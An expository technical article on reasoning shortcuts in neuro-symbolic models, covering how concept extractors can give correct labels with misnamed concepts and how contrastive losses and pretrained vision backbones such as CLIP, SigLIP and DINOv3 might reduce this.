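# Contrastive learning and pretrained vision features as remedies for reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic models

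## How a model can give right answers with wrong concepts

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules. In a common design, the neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network called the concept extractor takes an input such as a dashcam photograph and outputs probabilities for a few named concepts, like "there is a pedestrian" and "the light is red". Fixed logical rules, known as the prior knowledge, then derive the answer from those concepts. This design is attractive because its answers comply with the rules, people can look up which concepts produced a given answer, and engineers can reuse the trained concepts in a new task with different rules.

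Explanation and reuse work only if each concept means what its name suggests, and the usual training does not guarantee that. Developers mostly train these models on answers alone, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. The models often become accurate while their concepts stand for the wrong things, a failure researchers call a reasoning shortcut. In their survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) treat reasoning shortcuts as a modern case of the old question of how a symbol comes to be tied to the thing it names.

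Labelling the concepts is the most dependable remedy for reasoning shortcuts, but it is expensive, so there is interest in cheaper ones. These include contrastive losses, which train a network to represent altered copies of an image alike, and backbones pretrained on large image collections. Judging either remedy requires a fairly exact understanding of how a model can give right answers with wrong concepts.

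### Training on labels alone

Let $x$ be the input, $c$ a vector of concept values, $y$ the label and $K$ the rules. The concept extractor gives every possible concept vector a probability $p(c \mid x)$. The probability of a label is then the summed probability of all the concept vectors that yield that label under the rules:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c, y) \text{ satisfies } K\}\; p(c \mid x)$$

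The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A normalising constant would be needed if the rules allowed several labels for one concept vector, but in the tasks below each concept vector determines a single label. Training adjusts the extractor's weights to maximise the average of $\log p(y \mid x)$ over the training examples, without changing the rules. DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, is the best-known system of this type.

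The likelihood depends only on the total probability of the concept vectors that fit the label, not on how that probability is divided among them.

In a simplified driving task based on BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images, the car must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose that, for a picture of a red light on an empty road, the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" an independent probability of 0.2. The probability of "stop" is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. If the extractor instead gives "pedestrian" 0.9 and "red light" 0.2, the probability of "stop" is still 0.92. The loss is the same, so training does not push the model from the wrong reading to the right one, even if the training set contains every combination of lights and pedestrians.

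The mix-up does not cause wrong actions in a car that only has to stop or go under this rule. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, applied the same concepts to an autonomous ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency. If the extractor classifies pedestrians as red lights, a person on the road produces the concepts "red light" and "no pedestrian", and the ambulance goes even though the rules are applied correctly. The explanations are also wrong, even in the original car, which records a red light as its reason when it stops for a pedestrian.

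### Counting the ways to be wrong

Two assumptions make the problem countable. Each image determines its true concepts, and each concept vector determines its label. A function $\alpha$ from true concept vectors to predicted ones then describes what a trained extractor has done to the concepts. This function is the concept remapping. The intended remapping is the identity, which leaves every vector as it was. Any other remapping that still gives the correct label for everything in the training data is a reasoning shortcut, and the number of them is

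$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \in \mathrm{supp}(G)\big\} \; - \; 1$$

Here $g$ is a true concept vector, $\beta$ is the function that applies the rules to a concept vector and returns a label, $\mathrm{supp}(G)$ is the set of true concept vectors that occur in the training data, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of remappings that the extractor can learn. Subtracting 1 excludes the identity remapping.

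Four factors control the result. The first is the rules, which enter through $\beta$. With two binary concepts and the rule $y = 2c_1 + c_2$, each of the four concept vectors has its own label, so no shortcut exists. With the rule "$c_1$ or $c_2$", which is the driving rule reduced to its two hazards, three vectors share the label "stop". Each of these can be mapped to any of the three, so 27 remappings fit the labels, and 26 of them are wrong. The second factor is which combinations of concepts appear in the data. Each combination adds a condition that a remapping has to meet, so gaps in the data let more remappings through. The third is the training objective, which determines what that condition is. The formula above requires only correct labels, but an extra loss term, such as a contrastive loss, can require more. The fourth is the family of learnable extractors, $\mathcal{A}$. An unrestricted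 network can map any concept vector to any other, while a more constrained design rules out some of these mappings.

The formula covers only deterministic shortcuts, which send each true vector to one predicted vector. A model can also spread its probability over several predicted vectors. For predictors built on probabilistic logic, all optimal solutions of this kind are mixtures of deterministic ones, so if the count is zero, such a predictor has the right concepts when it reaches the maximum likelihood.

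Counting shortcuts by hand soon becomes impractical, because two binary concepts allow 4⁴ = 256 remappings and three allow 8⁸, or nearly 17 million. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, by Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and that counting them is #P-complete, so no known method is fast on every task. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, released countrss, a program that estimates the number of shortcuts before training by treating the problem as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

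### Two tasks small enough to count

The smallest standard example is XOR. The input shows two handwritten bits, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. A remapping of the four possible bit vectors keeps all labels correct if it sends 00 and 11 each to either 00 or 11, and sends 01 and 10 each to either 01 or 10. Each pair allows 2 × 2 choices, so 16 of the 256 remappings fit. One is the identity and the other 15 are shortcuts, although the training data are complete and free of noise.

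*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives a general formula for the number of concept remappings that still produce the right labels, assuming complete data and an unrestricted extractor. If $n_y$ concept vectors lead to label $y$, the number is the product of $n_y^{\,n_y}$ over all labels. For the parity of three bits, four vectors lead to each label, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 such remappings.

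If the same network processes each of the two bits separately, the number of shortcuts falls from 15 to one. The network must apply the same function to both bits, and there are only four functions from one bit to one bit: keep it, flip it, always output 0, or always output 1. The constant functions fail because they would give every input the label 0. Keeping both bits is the intended solution, so flipping both is the only shortcut. With three bits, flipping all of them changes the parity, so no shortcut remains.

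This restriction, called disentanglement, has a large effect in practice. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained three kinds of predictor on three-bit parity and on the sum of two handwritten digits, with every combination present in the data, and kept 30 runs of each that had nearly perfect likelihood. Without disentanglement, all the parity models and between 82.9% and 100% of the addition models had acquired shortcuts, while none of the models with it had.

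Using the same network to read each image separately works for digit sums because each image contains one concept. A photograph of a street, however, may show a pedestrian and a traffic light together. Even when each concept has its own image, sharing a network does not prevent shortcuts if there is too little training data. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this in their survey with an addition task that has just two training examples: images of a 4 and a 5, labelled 9, and images of a 3 and a 2, labelled 5.

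Suppose one network reads every digit and may output any value from 0 to 9. The first example requires that its values for the 4 and the 5 add up to 9, and ten pairs do, from 0 and 9 to 9 and 0. The second requires that its values for the 3 and the 2 add up to 5, and six pairs do. The two choices are independent, so 10 × 6 = 60 ways of assigning values to these four digits fit the data, and the 59 incorrect ones are shortcuts. One of them reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, which still gives the correct sums. The other six digits never appear, so the data don't constrain the network's output for them.

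Two more examples would force the reader to identify all four digits correctly. If the data also contain two 5s labelled 10, the reader must output 5 for a 5. It must then output 4 for a 4, because the 4 and 5 sum to 9. A 5 and a 3 labelled 8 determines the 3, which in turn determines the 2. More copies of the original two examples would not help, because they add no new combinations of digits.

The same problem occurs in larger versions of the task. In a variant called MNIST-EvenOdd, the training data include only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with both digits even and eight with both odd. Marconato and colleagues trained a predictor with the Semantic Loss, a penalty for outputs that conflict with the rules. Its F1 score was 99.3 out of 100 on the labels and 0.2 on the concepts. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.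 The extractor already read each digit separately.

The number of possible wrong solutions doesn't measure how often they occur. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) trained models on digit arithmetic with ten random seeds and looked for inputs where the model got the digits wrong but the answer right. This happened 94 times in 40,000 evaluations, always when the target was a product of zero, where one digit is 0 and the other can be anything. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took the role of zero, all such errors moved to the corresponding target. Twelve other targets were also ambiguous under the rules and architecture but produced no such errors. Ambiguity in the rules is therefore necessary for a shortcut, but training determines which ambiguities lead to errors, and with plenty of varied data only a few may do so.

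### Collapse, swap, and how to measure them

Shortcuts include collapses and swaps, and the difference matters for any attempt to remove them. In a collapse, the extractor maps several true concept values to one predicted value, as when the reader above outputs 4 for both a 2 and a 5. In a swap, the extractor keeps the true values distinct but gives them the wrong names, as when the XOR network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

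A remedy that only kept distinct values distinct, and did so perfectly, would remove every collapse and leave every swap. For complete data and an unrestricted extractor, Marconato, Teso and Passerini showed that the number of fitting remappings then falls from the product of $n_y^{\,n_y}$ to the product of $n_y!$, where $n_y$ is the number of concept combinations with label $y$. In two-bit XOR, this leaves 4 remappings instead of 16, so 3 of the 15 shortcuts survive. In three-bit parity, 576 of 65,536 remain, still far too many to single out the correct one. In the addition task with two examples, enumerating the 60 cases shows that 24 are collapses and 35 are swaps, so more than half of the shortcuts would remain.

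In some tasks, preventing collapse is enough to rule out every shortcut. Takemura and colleagues analyse one such task, MNIST-Half, which has the digits 0 to 4 and the training sums 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. The sums fix the values of 0 and 1. For the other three digits, two wrong assignments also fit the sums. One reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, and the other reads them as 4, 1 and 2. Both are collapses, because the first gives 2 and 4 the same value and the second gives 3 the same value as 1. If the extractor has to keep all five digits apart, only the correct reading is left. How much a remedy against collapse can achieve therefore depends partly on the rules and the data, and one can often work it out before training.

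Label accuracy cannot reveal either failure. A remapping is counted only if it gives the right label for every combination of concepts in the training data, so it also gives the right label on any number of new test images with the same combinations. On the full BDD-OIA driving task, which has 21 binary concepts, Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog trained on action labels reached an F1 score of 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the concepts. For some actions, the model had mapped all the true concept vectors to a single predicted one. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score slightly, to 68.2, so choosing between the two models by action score would favor the one with worse concepts.

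Detecting the problem thus takes test examples with known concepts. Concept accuracy is the share of concept values that the extractor predicts correctly on them. The collapse measure, which comes from Bortolotti and colleagues, starts from a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true concept value (or combination of values) and a column for each predicted one. If the matrix has $m$ columns and $p$ of them contain at least one non-zero entry, then

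$$\mathrm{Collapse} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}$$

A value of 0 means the model uses every available concept value, and a value near 1 means it uses only a few. Two XOR shortcuts, with all four inputs equally common, show why one number is not enough.

| True bits | Label | Intended | A collapse | A swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 00 | 00 | 11 |
| 01 | 1 | 01 | 01 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 01 | 01 |
| 11 | 0 | 11 | 00 | 00 |
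| Label accuracy | | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Concept accuracy | | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Collapse | | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The swap gets every bit wrong but has a perfect collapse score, so a low collapse value reported without concept accuracy doesn't rule out that every concept is misnamed. The measure can also understate collapse, because a column counts as used after one stray prediction. A model that maps nearly all inputs to two values but occasionally predicts each of the others will score close to 0.

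When no concept labels are available, a weaker check is to train several predictors to high label accuracy from different random starting points and compare their concepts. If a task has no shortcuts, optimal models must agree on their concepts, so disagreement suggests that the task has shortcuts. Agreement is only weak evidence that it has none, since all of the models may have learned the same shortcut.

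## The case for contrastive losses

Training on answers alone leaves information in the images unused. Shifting a photograph of a red light a few pixels to the left does not change the light's color, so the concept extractor should output the same concepts for both versions. Two photographs picked at random usually differ in some way, so an extractor that outputs the same concepts for all photographs has probably lost information. A contrastive loss uses both facts for training, without concept labels, by pulling together the outputs for two altered copies of one image and pushing apart the outputs for different images.

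A contrastive loss changes only one of the four factors that affect the number of shortcuts, the training objective. In their survey of remedies, Marconato and colleagues give the example of an extractor that reads both 3s and 5s as 4, as some shortcuts in the small addition task do. This extractor has a high contrastive loss because it gives the same output for digits that look different.

Supporters of contrastive losses also have an explanation for why collapse is so common. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) attributes it to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find the simplest concepts that give the right labels. Suppose the label is whether the sum of two digits is even. An extractor that only separates odd digits from even ones gets every label right, so the label loss doesn't push it to tell a 2 from an 8. On this view,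 a contrastive loss counteracts the bias by pushing apart the representations of different images, including those of a 2 and an 8.

### One training step

Most contrastive methods for images follow SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR draws a batch of $N$ images and makes two views of each by applying two random augmentations separately. Chen and colleagues used a random crop resized to the original size, a random colour distortion and a random blur. An encoder network turns each view into a vector of features, and a small second network, the projection head, turns that into a shorter vector $z$. SimCLR computes the loss by comparing the vectors $z$ of all the views in the batch, then adjusts the weights of both networks.

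Two views of one image form a positive pair, and the views of the other images in the batch serve as negatives, so there is no need to collect negatives separately. A larger batch supplies more of them. At a batch size of 8,192, each positive pair has 16,382 negatives.

The loss itself, InfoNCE, comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It works like a multiple-choice question: given one view, which of the candidates comes from the same image? Let $z_i$ be the vector for the first view of image $i$ and $z'_i$ the vector for its second view. Then

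$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z'_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z'_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The numerator is the term for the positive pair, and the denominator adds the terms for the $N-1$ negatives to it. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, and the loss is 0 only if that probability is 1. The positive temperature $\tau$ divides every similarity before the exponential.

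SimCLR's version also counts the first views of the other images as negatives, for a total of $2(N-1)$. Chen and colleagues named this loss NT-Xent, but *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) points out that most later papers use the name InfoNCE for it too.

Take a batch of three handwritten digits, a 2, a 4 and a 5, with invented similarities between their first and second views.

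| First view | Second view of the 2 | Second view of the 4 | Second view of the 5 | Loss, τ = 0.5 | Loss, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.049 |
| Mean | | | | 0.48 | 0.019 |

For the 2, dividing the similarities by the temperature of 0.5 gives 1.8, 0.2 and 0.6. Their exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 1.82, which add up to 9.09. The right answer has probability 6.05 / 9.09 = 0.67, so the loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.41. The 5 has the highest loss because its two views are less alike and its first view somewhat resembles the 2.

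Lowering the temperature concentrates the loss on pairs the model nearly confuses, such as the 5 and the 2, while raising it spreads the loss over the whole batch. The 5 accounts for 41% of the total loss at a temperature of 0.5 and 89% at 0.1. Within its row, the similarity to the 2 makes up 69% of the negatives' weight at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1.

### Where to attach the loss

The formula does not specify which vectors to compare. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the most direct choice is the predicted concept distribution, which the rules use. The 2025 experiments in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models* compared the concept distributions of a batch with those of its augmented copies. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) had used a similar idea for clustering in *Contrastive Clustering*. They built a matrix with a row for each image and a column for each cluster, treated each row as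 a soft label for its image and each column as a description of its cluster, and applied a contrastive loss to both the rows and the columns.

The advantage is that a collapse in the concepts shows up immediately in the loss. The drawback is that a distribution over ten digits allows only ten outputs that are completely dissimilar from one another. A batch of 128 digits must also contain many pairs that show the same digit, and the loss pushes these apart too.

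Another option is to attach the loss to the features beneath the concept classifier, usually through a projection head. Chen and colleagues found that the encoder learned substantially better features when they put a small nonlinear head between the features and the loss, then discarded the head after training. But a loss on the features does not directly constrain the concepts. The 2s and the 5s may form separate clusters, and the classifier can still label both as "4". The contrastive loss makes the correct concepts easier to extract from the features, but the label loss may not lead the classifier to extract them.

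Developers can also use the contrastive loss in a separate training phase. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which developers pretrain an encoder on unlabelled data, then either fine-tune it or train a small prediction head on the labels they have. The pretraining can use images that have no task labels, and developers don't have to balance the two losses. The resulting features can be very good. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Chen and colleagues reached 76.5% accuracy with a linear probe on SimCLR features. After fine-tuning with 1% of the labels, the correct class was among the model's top five guesses 85.8% of the time. Those results come from training on class labels, though, and a neuro-symbolic predictor gets only the labels that its rules derive from the concepts. Once that training starts, no term in the objective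 counteracts collapse. The concept classifier can still merge values when the backbone is frozen, and fine-tuning the backbone allows the features to merge too.

If the two losses run together, the objective is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the usual loss on the answers, and $w$ is the weight of the contrastive term. At $w = 0$ the model trains on answers alone. In principle any positive weight makes a difference, because all the shortcuts have the same label loss and the contrastive term then determines which has the lowest total loss.

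Suppose the extractor is certain about every digit and the loss compares its concept outputs, so that two views have similarity 1 if they get the same value and 0 if they don't. At a temperature of 0.5, an extractor that reads the 2, the 4 and the 5 correctly has a contrastive loss of 0.24. The shortcut from the addition task that reads them as 4, 5 and 4 has a loss of 0.59. With $w = 0.1$, the correct reading is ahead by about 0.035 in the total. (An extractor that gave the three digits three different wrong names would also score 0.24, so the term does nothing about swaps.)

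In actual training, which follows gradients from a random starting point, the weight on the contrastive term matters. If it is too small, the model may settle into a shortcut before the contrastive term has had much effect. If it is too large, the model may get better at telling images apart but worse at predicting the labels. The 2025 experiments used 0.1, the smallest value in a search that went up to 10. The search kept only the models with the best label scores on validation data, and these scores cannot separate a shortcut from the intended concepts, so the choice of 0.1 shows little about which weight is best for the concepts.

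### Why collapse becomes costly

The three-digit calculation is a small case of a general result. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, showed that the contrastive loss splits into two parts when the number of negatives is large. Let $f(x)$ be the feature vector of an input, scaled to length 1, so that all features lie on the surface of a sphere in many dimensions. As the number of negatives $M$ grows, the loss approaches

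$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} - \log M \;\to\; -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^{\top} f(x^+)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\big[e^{f(x)^{\top} f(x^-)/\tau}\big]\Big]$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are a positive pair and $x^-$ is a random other input. Wang and Isola call the property behind the first term alignment: it is lowest exactly when both views of every image have the same features. The second term measures uniformity and is lowest when the features spread evenly over the sphere, provided that such an encoder exists.

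An encoder that gives every image the same output aligns the two views of each image perfectly, but it also makes the loss's second term as high as it can be, and the two terms cancel to 0. To lower the loss, the encoder has to spread out its outputs for different images while keeping those for the two views of each image close together.

The same formula shows how much the contrastive loss penalizes a collapse in the concepts. Assume again that the extractor is certain of every output, that the ten digits are equally common and that the temperature is 0.5. An extractor that uses all ten values scores −1.51, one that only separates odd from even scores −0.57, and one that always gives the same answer scores 0. If the label is the parity of a sum, the label loss does not penalize the odd-even extractor, so only the gap of 0.94 in the contrastive term favors the extractor that uses all ten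 values.

But uniformity favours using all values equally often, even when the true concepts are not equally common. If 10% of the images contain a pedestrian, an extractor that detects pedestrians perfectly scores −0.23. An extractor that used the "pedestrian" output for a feature present in half of the images, such as daylight, would score −0.57, which is lower and therefore better. For a rare concept the two losses may conflict, and the label loss has to be strong enough to outweigh uniformity.

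### Which features survive

Uniformity favors encoders that keep images apart, but it doesn't determine which features they should use to do so. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved that under certain conditions the augmentations determine this. They assume that each image is generated from a hidden vector with two parts. Content is the part that augmentation never changes, and style is the part that it may change. For a handwritten digit under small shifts, the digit's identity is content and its position is style.

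The theorem concerns an encoder $g$ that has as many outputs as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1, and that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\rVert^2\big] - H\big(g(x)\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the augmented version of $x$ and $H$ is the entropy, which measures how widely the outputs spread. The two terms are again alignment and uniformity, and InfoNCE behaves approximately like this objective when there are many negatives. By the theorem, $g(x) = h(c)$, where $c$ is the true content and $h$ is some invertible function, so the encoder keeps all of the content and none of the style.

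The proof starts from a function that uses only content and spreads its outputs evenly, which achieves the lowest possible loss. Any other optimal encoder must therefore also give both views the same output and spread its outputs evenly. It cannot depend on style, because its output would then sometimes differ between the two views. If it is smooth and maps the content distribution to an even spread, it must be invertible.

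The theorem assumes that the hidden variables are continuous, with a probability density that is smooth and positive almost everywhere, and that the process that renders them into an image is smooth and invertible. Every style variable must have some chance of changing, and the change must be able to take it to any value near its old one. The result also holds only for unlimited data and a perfectly minimised loss. However, von Kügelgen and colleagues allow content and style to depend on each other, unlike much of the earlier theory.

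They tested the result by training an encoder with InfoNCE on synthetic data with five content and five style variables. They could recover 98% to 100% of the variation in the content variables from the encoder's output in all four settings. They could recover 6% or 7% of the variation in the style variables when the variables were independent, and 80% when content influenced style.

The theorem's assumptions only partly fit concepts under rules. The invertible rendering process is much like the assumption, used in counting shortcuts, that each image determines its true concepts. Continuity fits less well, because concepts such as whether a light is red take finitely many values, which can't spread evenly over a continuous range. The proof therefore doesn't carry over as it stands. Von Kügelgen and colleagues expect their results to hold more broadly and leave discrete variables to later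 work. An invertible function on a finite set of values only renames them, so the nearest discrete equivalent of the theorem would rule out collapse but allow any swap. With several concepts in one image, $h$ could also scramble them together, because the theorem recovers the content as a block and not variable by variable.

A further mismatch, which seems more serious in practice, is that content includes everything the augmentations leave unchanged, usually far more than the concepts in the rules. If the augmentations only shift and blur a digit, its slant may count as content along with its identity. In a street photograph, the buildings may count as well. A concept layer with ten possible values cannot represent all of this. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave their encoder fewer outputs than there were content variables, it learned a mixture of those variables. The theorem gives no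 reason to expect a ten-valued output to encode the digit's identity rather than another feature that the augmentations preserve.

The theorem covers only the contrastive loss, but a neuro-symbolic predictor also has a label loss. The label loss can push the output towards features that matter for the answer, and the rules can then help determine which concept each feature represents. Together, the two losses can achieve what neither does alone, but only in tasks whose rules and data are as restrictive as those of MNIST-Half.

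### Reconstruction without a decoder

Marconato and colleagues defend contrastive learning mainly on practical grounds, by comparing it with reconstruction, which adds a decoder that redraws the input from the predicted concepts. If the extractor labels both 2s and 5s as 4, the decoder cannot reliably draw the right digit, and the loss stays high. Because handwriting varies, the extractor usually has to output style variables too, so that the decoder can reproduce a particular person's 5. Reconstruction provably removes shortcuts that merge values if the concepts do not depend on style.

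Reconstruction needs a decoder, which makes the model larger and harder to train. On dashcam images it may be unworkable, because redrawing a pedestrian means separating the person from the background, which may require bounding boxes or segmentation masks. A contrastive loss works against the same collapses without a decoder. Developers can use a stock implementation of InfoNCE, and Marconato and colleagues consider it significantly easier to optimise, but they state that it has no formal guarantee of reducing shortcuts. In their overview of remedies, reconstruction has such a guarantee, and contrastive learning is marked as unevaluated on every group of tasks (digit arithmetic, logic puzzles, rendered scenes and driving).

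Some work has tried the combination, however. Sansone and Manhaeve (2023), in *Learning Symbolic Representations Through Joint GEnerative and DIscriminative Training*, proposed GEDI, which joins self-supervised objectives to a generative model of the images. It can be trained together with a neuro-symbolic system, without extra supervision or separate pretraining. The logical constraints improved its performance when data were scarce, so the rules can also improve the representation. A later paper, *Unifying Self-Supervised Clustering and Energy-Based Models* (2024), applied GEDI to symbol grounding on handwritten digits. Because GEDI also models the images, its results don't isolate the effect of contrastive learning.

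Few newer papers appear to add a contrastive term to training under rules. The clearest case is the 2025 work with InfoNCE on the concept distribution, where the models had to learn the rules as well as the concepts. In these experiments, the contrastive term reduced collapse but did not improve the concepts.

Other recent methods get their structure from a few labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) represents each concept by a prototype, the average of the features of a few labelled examples, and classifies a new image by its distance to the prototypes. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled image per concept. It matches or exceeds the concept accuracy of the 2025 method without a loss designed for each task, and cuts training time per epoch by up to half.

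These methods are alternatives to contrastive losses, but the two could also be combined. According to Marconato and colleagues, one labelled prototype per concept reduces the number of deterministic shortcuts to what full concept supervision would leave, provided that the concepts form separate clusters in the feature space. A contrastive loss could help produce these clusters, and the labelled images would identify which concept each cluster represents, which the loss cannot do.

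## The case for pretrained vision features

A contrastive loss uses only the task's images, and it competes with the label loss for the same weights. The other low-effort remedy is to use pretrained features. A developer downloads a backbone already trained on millions or billions of other images, puts a small concept classifier on top, and trains on answers under the rules as before.

Supporters argue that a pretrained vision backbone already separates the things people name. If photographs with a pedestrian lie in one region of its feature space and photographs with a red light in another, a simple boundary can detect either, and the intended concepts become the easiest solution for training to find. An extractor with random initial weights has to learn from pixels what a pedestrian looks like, and training on the label "stop" reinforces any visual feature that predicts stopping.

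In their survey, Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining on images and captions to do implicitly what two known remedies, concept supervision and multi-task learning, do explicitly. A model could hardly match a huge number of captions to their images unless its features separated elementary properties such as color and shape.

Multi-task learning trains one extractor on several tasks with different rules, so that each task rules out some shortcuts. In an addition task with two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, 60 ways of reading the digits fit the sums. If the model must also predict the products, 20 and 6, only four ways fit: the intended reading and three shortcuts that swap 4 with 5, 2 with 3, or both. Marconato and colleagues, who use this example, overlook these swaps and state that only the intended reading is left. Pretraining on millions of captions would act like training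 on a very long list of such tasks. Marconato and colleagues call the benefit plausible, depending on the domain, and warn that large pretrained models still miss some basic visual concepts.

### How the main kinds of backbone learn

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, learns from images paired with captions. Its image encoder and text encoder turn a batch of $N$ pairs into $N$ image vectors and $N$ caption vectors. The loss is InfoNCE with captions in place of second views. For each image, the model must pick out its own caption from the $N$ in the batch, and for each caption its own image. Augmentation matters much less than in SimCLR, because the caption determines what two images have in common. Two photographs of different dogs end up with similar vectors if people describe them in similar words.

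SigLIP, a later model from Google, replaces the multiple-choice question with a yes-or-no question for every combination of image and caption. If $u_i$ is the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ that of caption $j$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log \sigma\big(s_{ij}\,(t\,u_i^{\top}v_j + b)\big)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 if image and caption belong together and −1 if they don't, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $t$ and $b$ are learned. A batch of three pairs gives nine questions, and the answer to three of them is yes. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds writing captions, predicting masked parts of the image, and self-distillation to the training objectives. It beats the first version at every model size, including at zero-shot classification, where the model assigns an image to the class whose written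 name fits it best.

Self-distillation is the main principle of the DINO family, which learns without any text. Two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of one image. Each outputs a probability distribution over a large set of categories that have no names. Training adjusts the student to minimise

$$-\sum_k p^{\text{teacher}}_k(x_1)\,\log p^{\text{student}}_k(x_2)$$

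where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two crops, and then sets the teacher's weights to a slowly moving average of the student's. The teacher sees only large crops and the student also sees small ones, so the student has to infer the whole from a part. There are no negatives. To stop both networks from giving every image the same output, the method subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs, so that no category dominates, and sharpens them with a low temperature, so that they don't become uniform.

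The current version is DINOv3, from August 2025. Its developers trained it on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), which compares vision models on ultrasound images and still uses DINOv3 as a strong baseline. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) reports that the largest model has 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 1.1 billion in DINOv2. Most users work with smaller models that the developers trained to imitate the largest one, such as ViT-B/16, which has 86 million parameters.

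*DINOv3* (Siméoni et al., 2025) also addressed a problem that matters for rules about street scenes. These backbones output one vector for the whole image and one for each small patch. During long training, the patch vectors can get worse while the whole-image vector keeps improving, and a pedestrian may occupy only a few patches. The remedy, Gram anchoring, uses a table of the similarities between all pairs of patches, $QQ^{\top}$, where the rows of $Q$ are the patch vectors scaled to length 1. Training penalises the student when its table differs from that of an earlier snapshot of the teacher, whose patch vectors were still good. *GramLoop* (2026), a method that works on a frozen DINOv3, points out that the vectors may change as long as their relations stay the same. For instance, rotating all of them together leaves the table unchanged. DINO training thus shapes the relations between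 features but does not assign names to them.

Object detectors learn from images in which annotators have drawn a box around each object and labelled its class. Faster R-CNN, the detector used in much of the driving work on reasoning shortcuts, proposes regions that may contain an object, classifies each region and adjusts its edges. Its training loss penalises wrong classes and misplaced edges. If the classes match the concepts in the rules, this training amounts to concept supervision with labels that somebody else has already made.

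Detectors also make disentanglement possible by dividing a scene into objects that the same classifier can process separately. Marconato and colleagues note that applying disentanglement to BDD-OIA requires either bounding boxes, which developers seldom have, or a detector's predictions, which can add noise.

### Attaching a backbone to the rules

The extractor is $f(x) = h(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the backbone and $h$ is the concept classifier, or head. Developers can attach the backbone and head to a rule layer in three main ways.

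With a frozen backbone, training changes only the head, usually a single linear layer. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) did this on BDD-OIA in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, training a linear layer to predict the 21 concepts from a vector of 2,048 numbers per image. Earlier work had produced these vectors with both a Faster R-CNN pretrained on driving images and part of an older concept model. Such a layer has only 43,029 weights, including one offset per concept. Because the features never change, they need to be computed only once per image.

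Partial fine-tuning also updates the last few layers of the backbone, or small added modules called adapters, while the early layers stay fixed. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, often with a lower learning rate for the backbone than for the head so that the first few steps don't erase the pretrained features.

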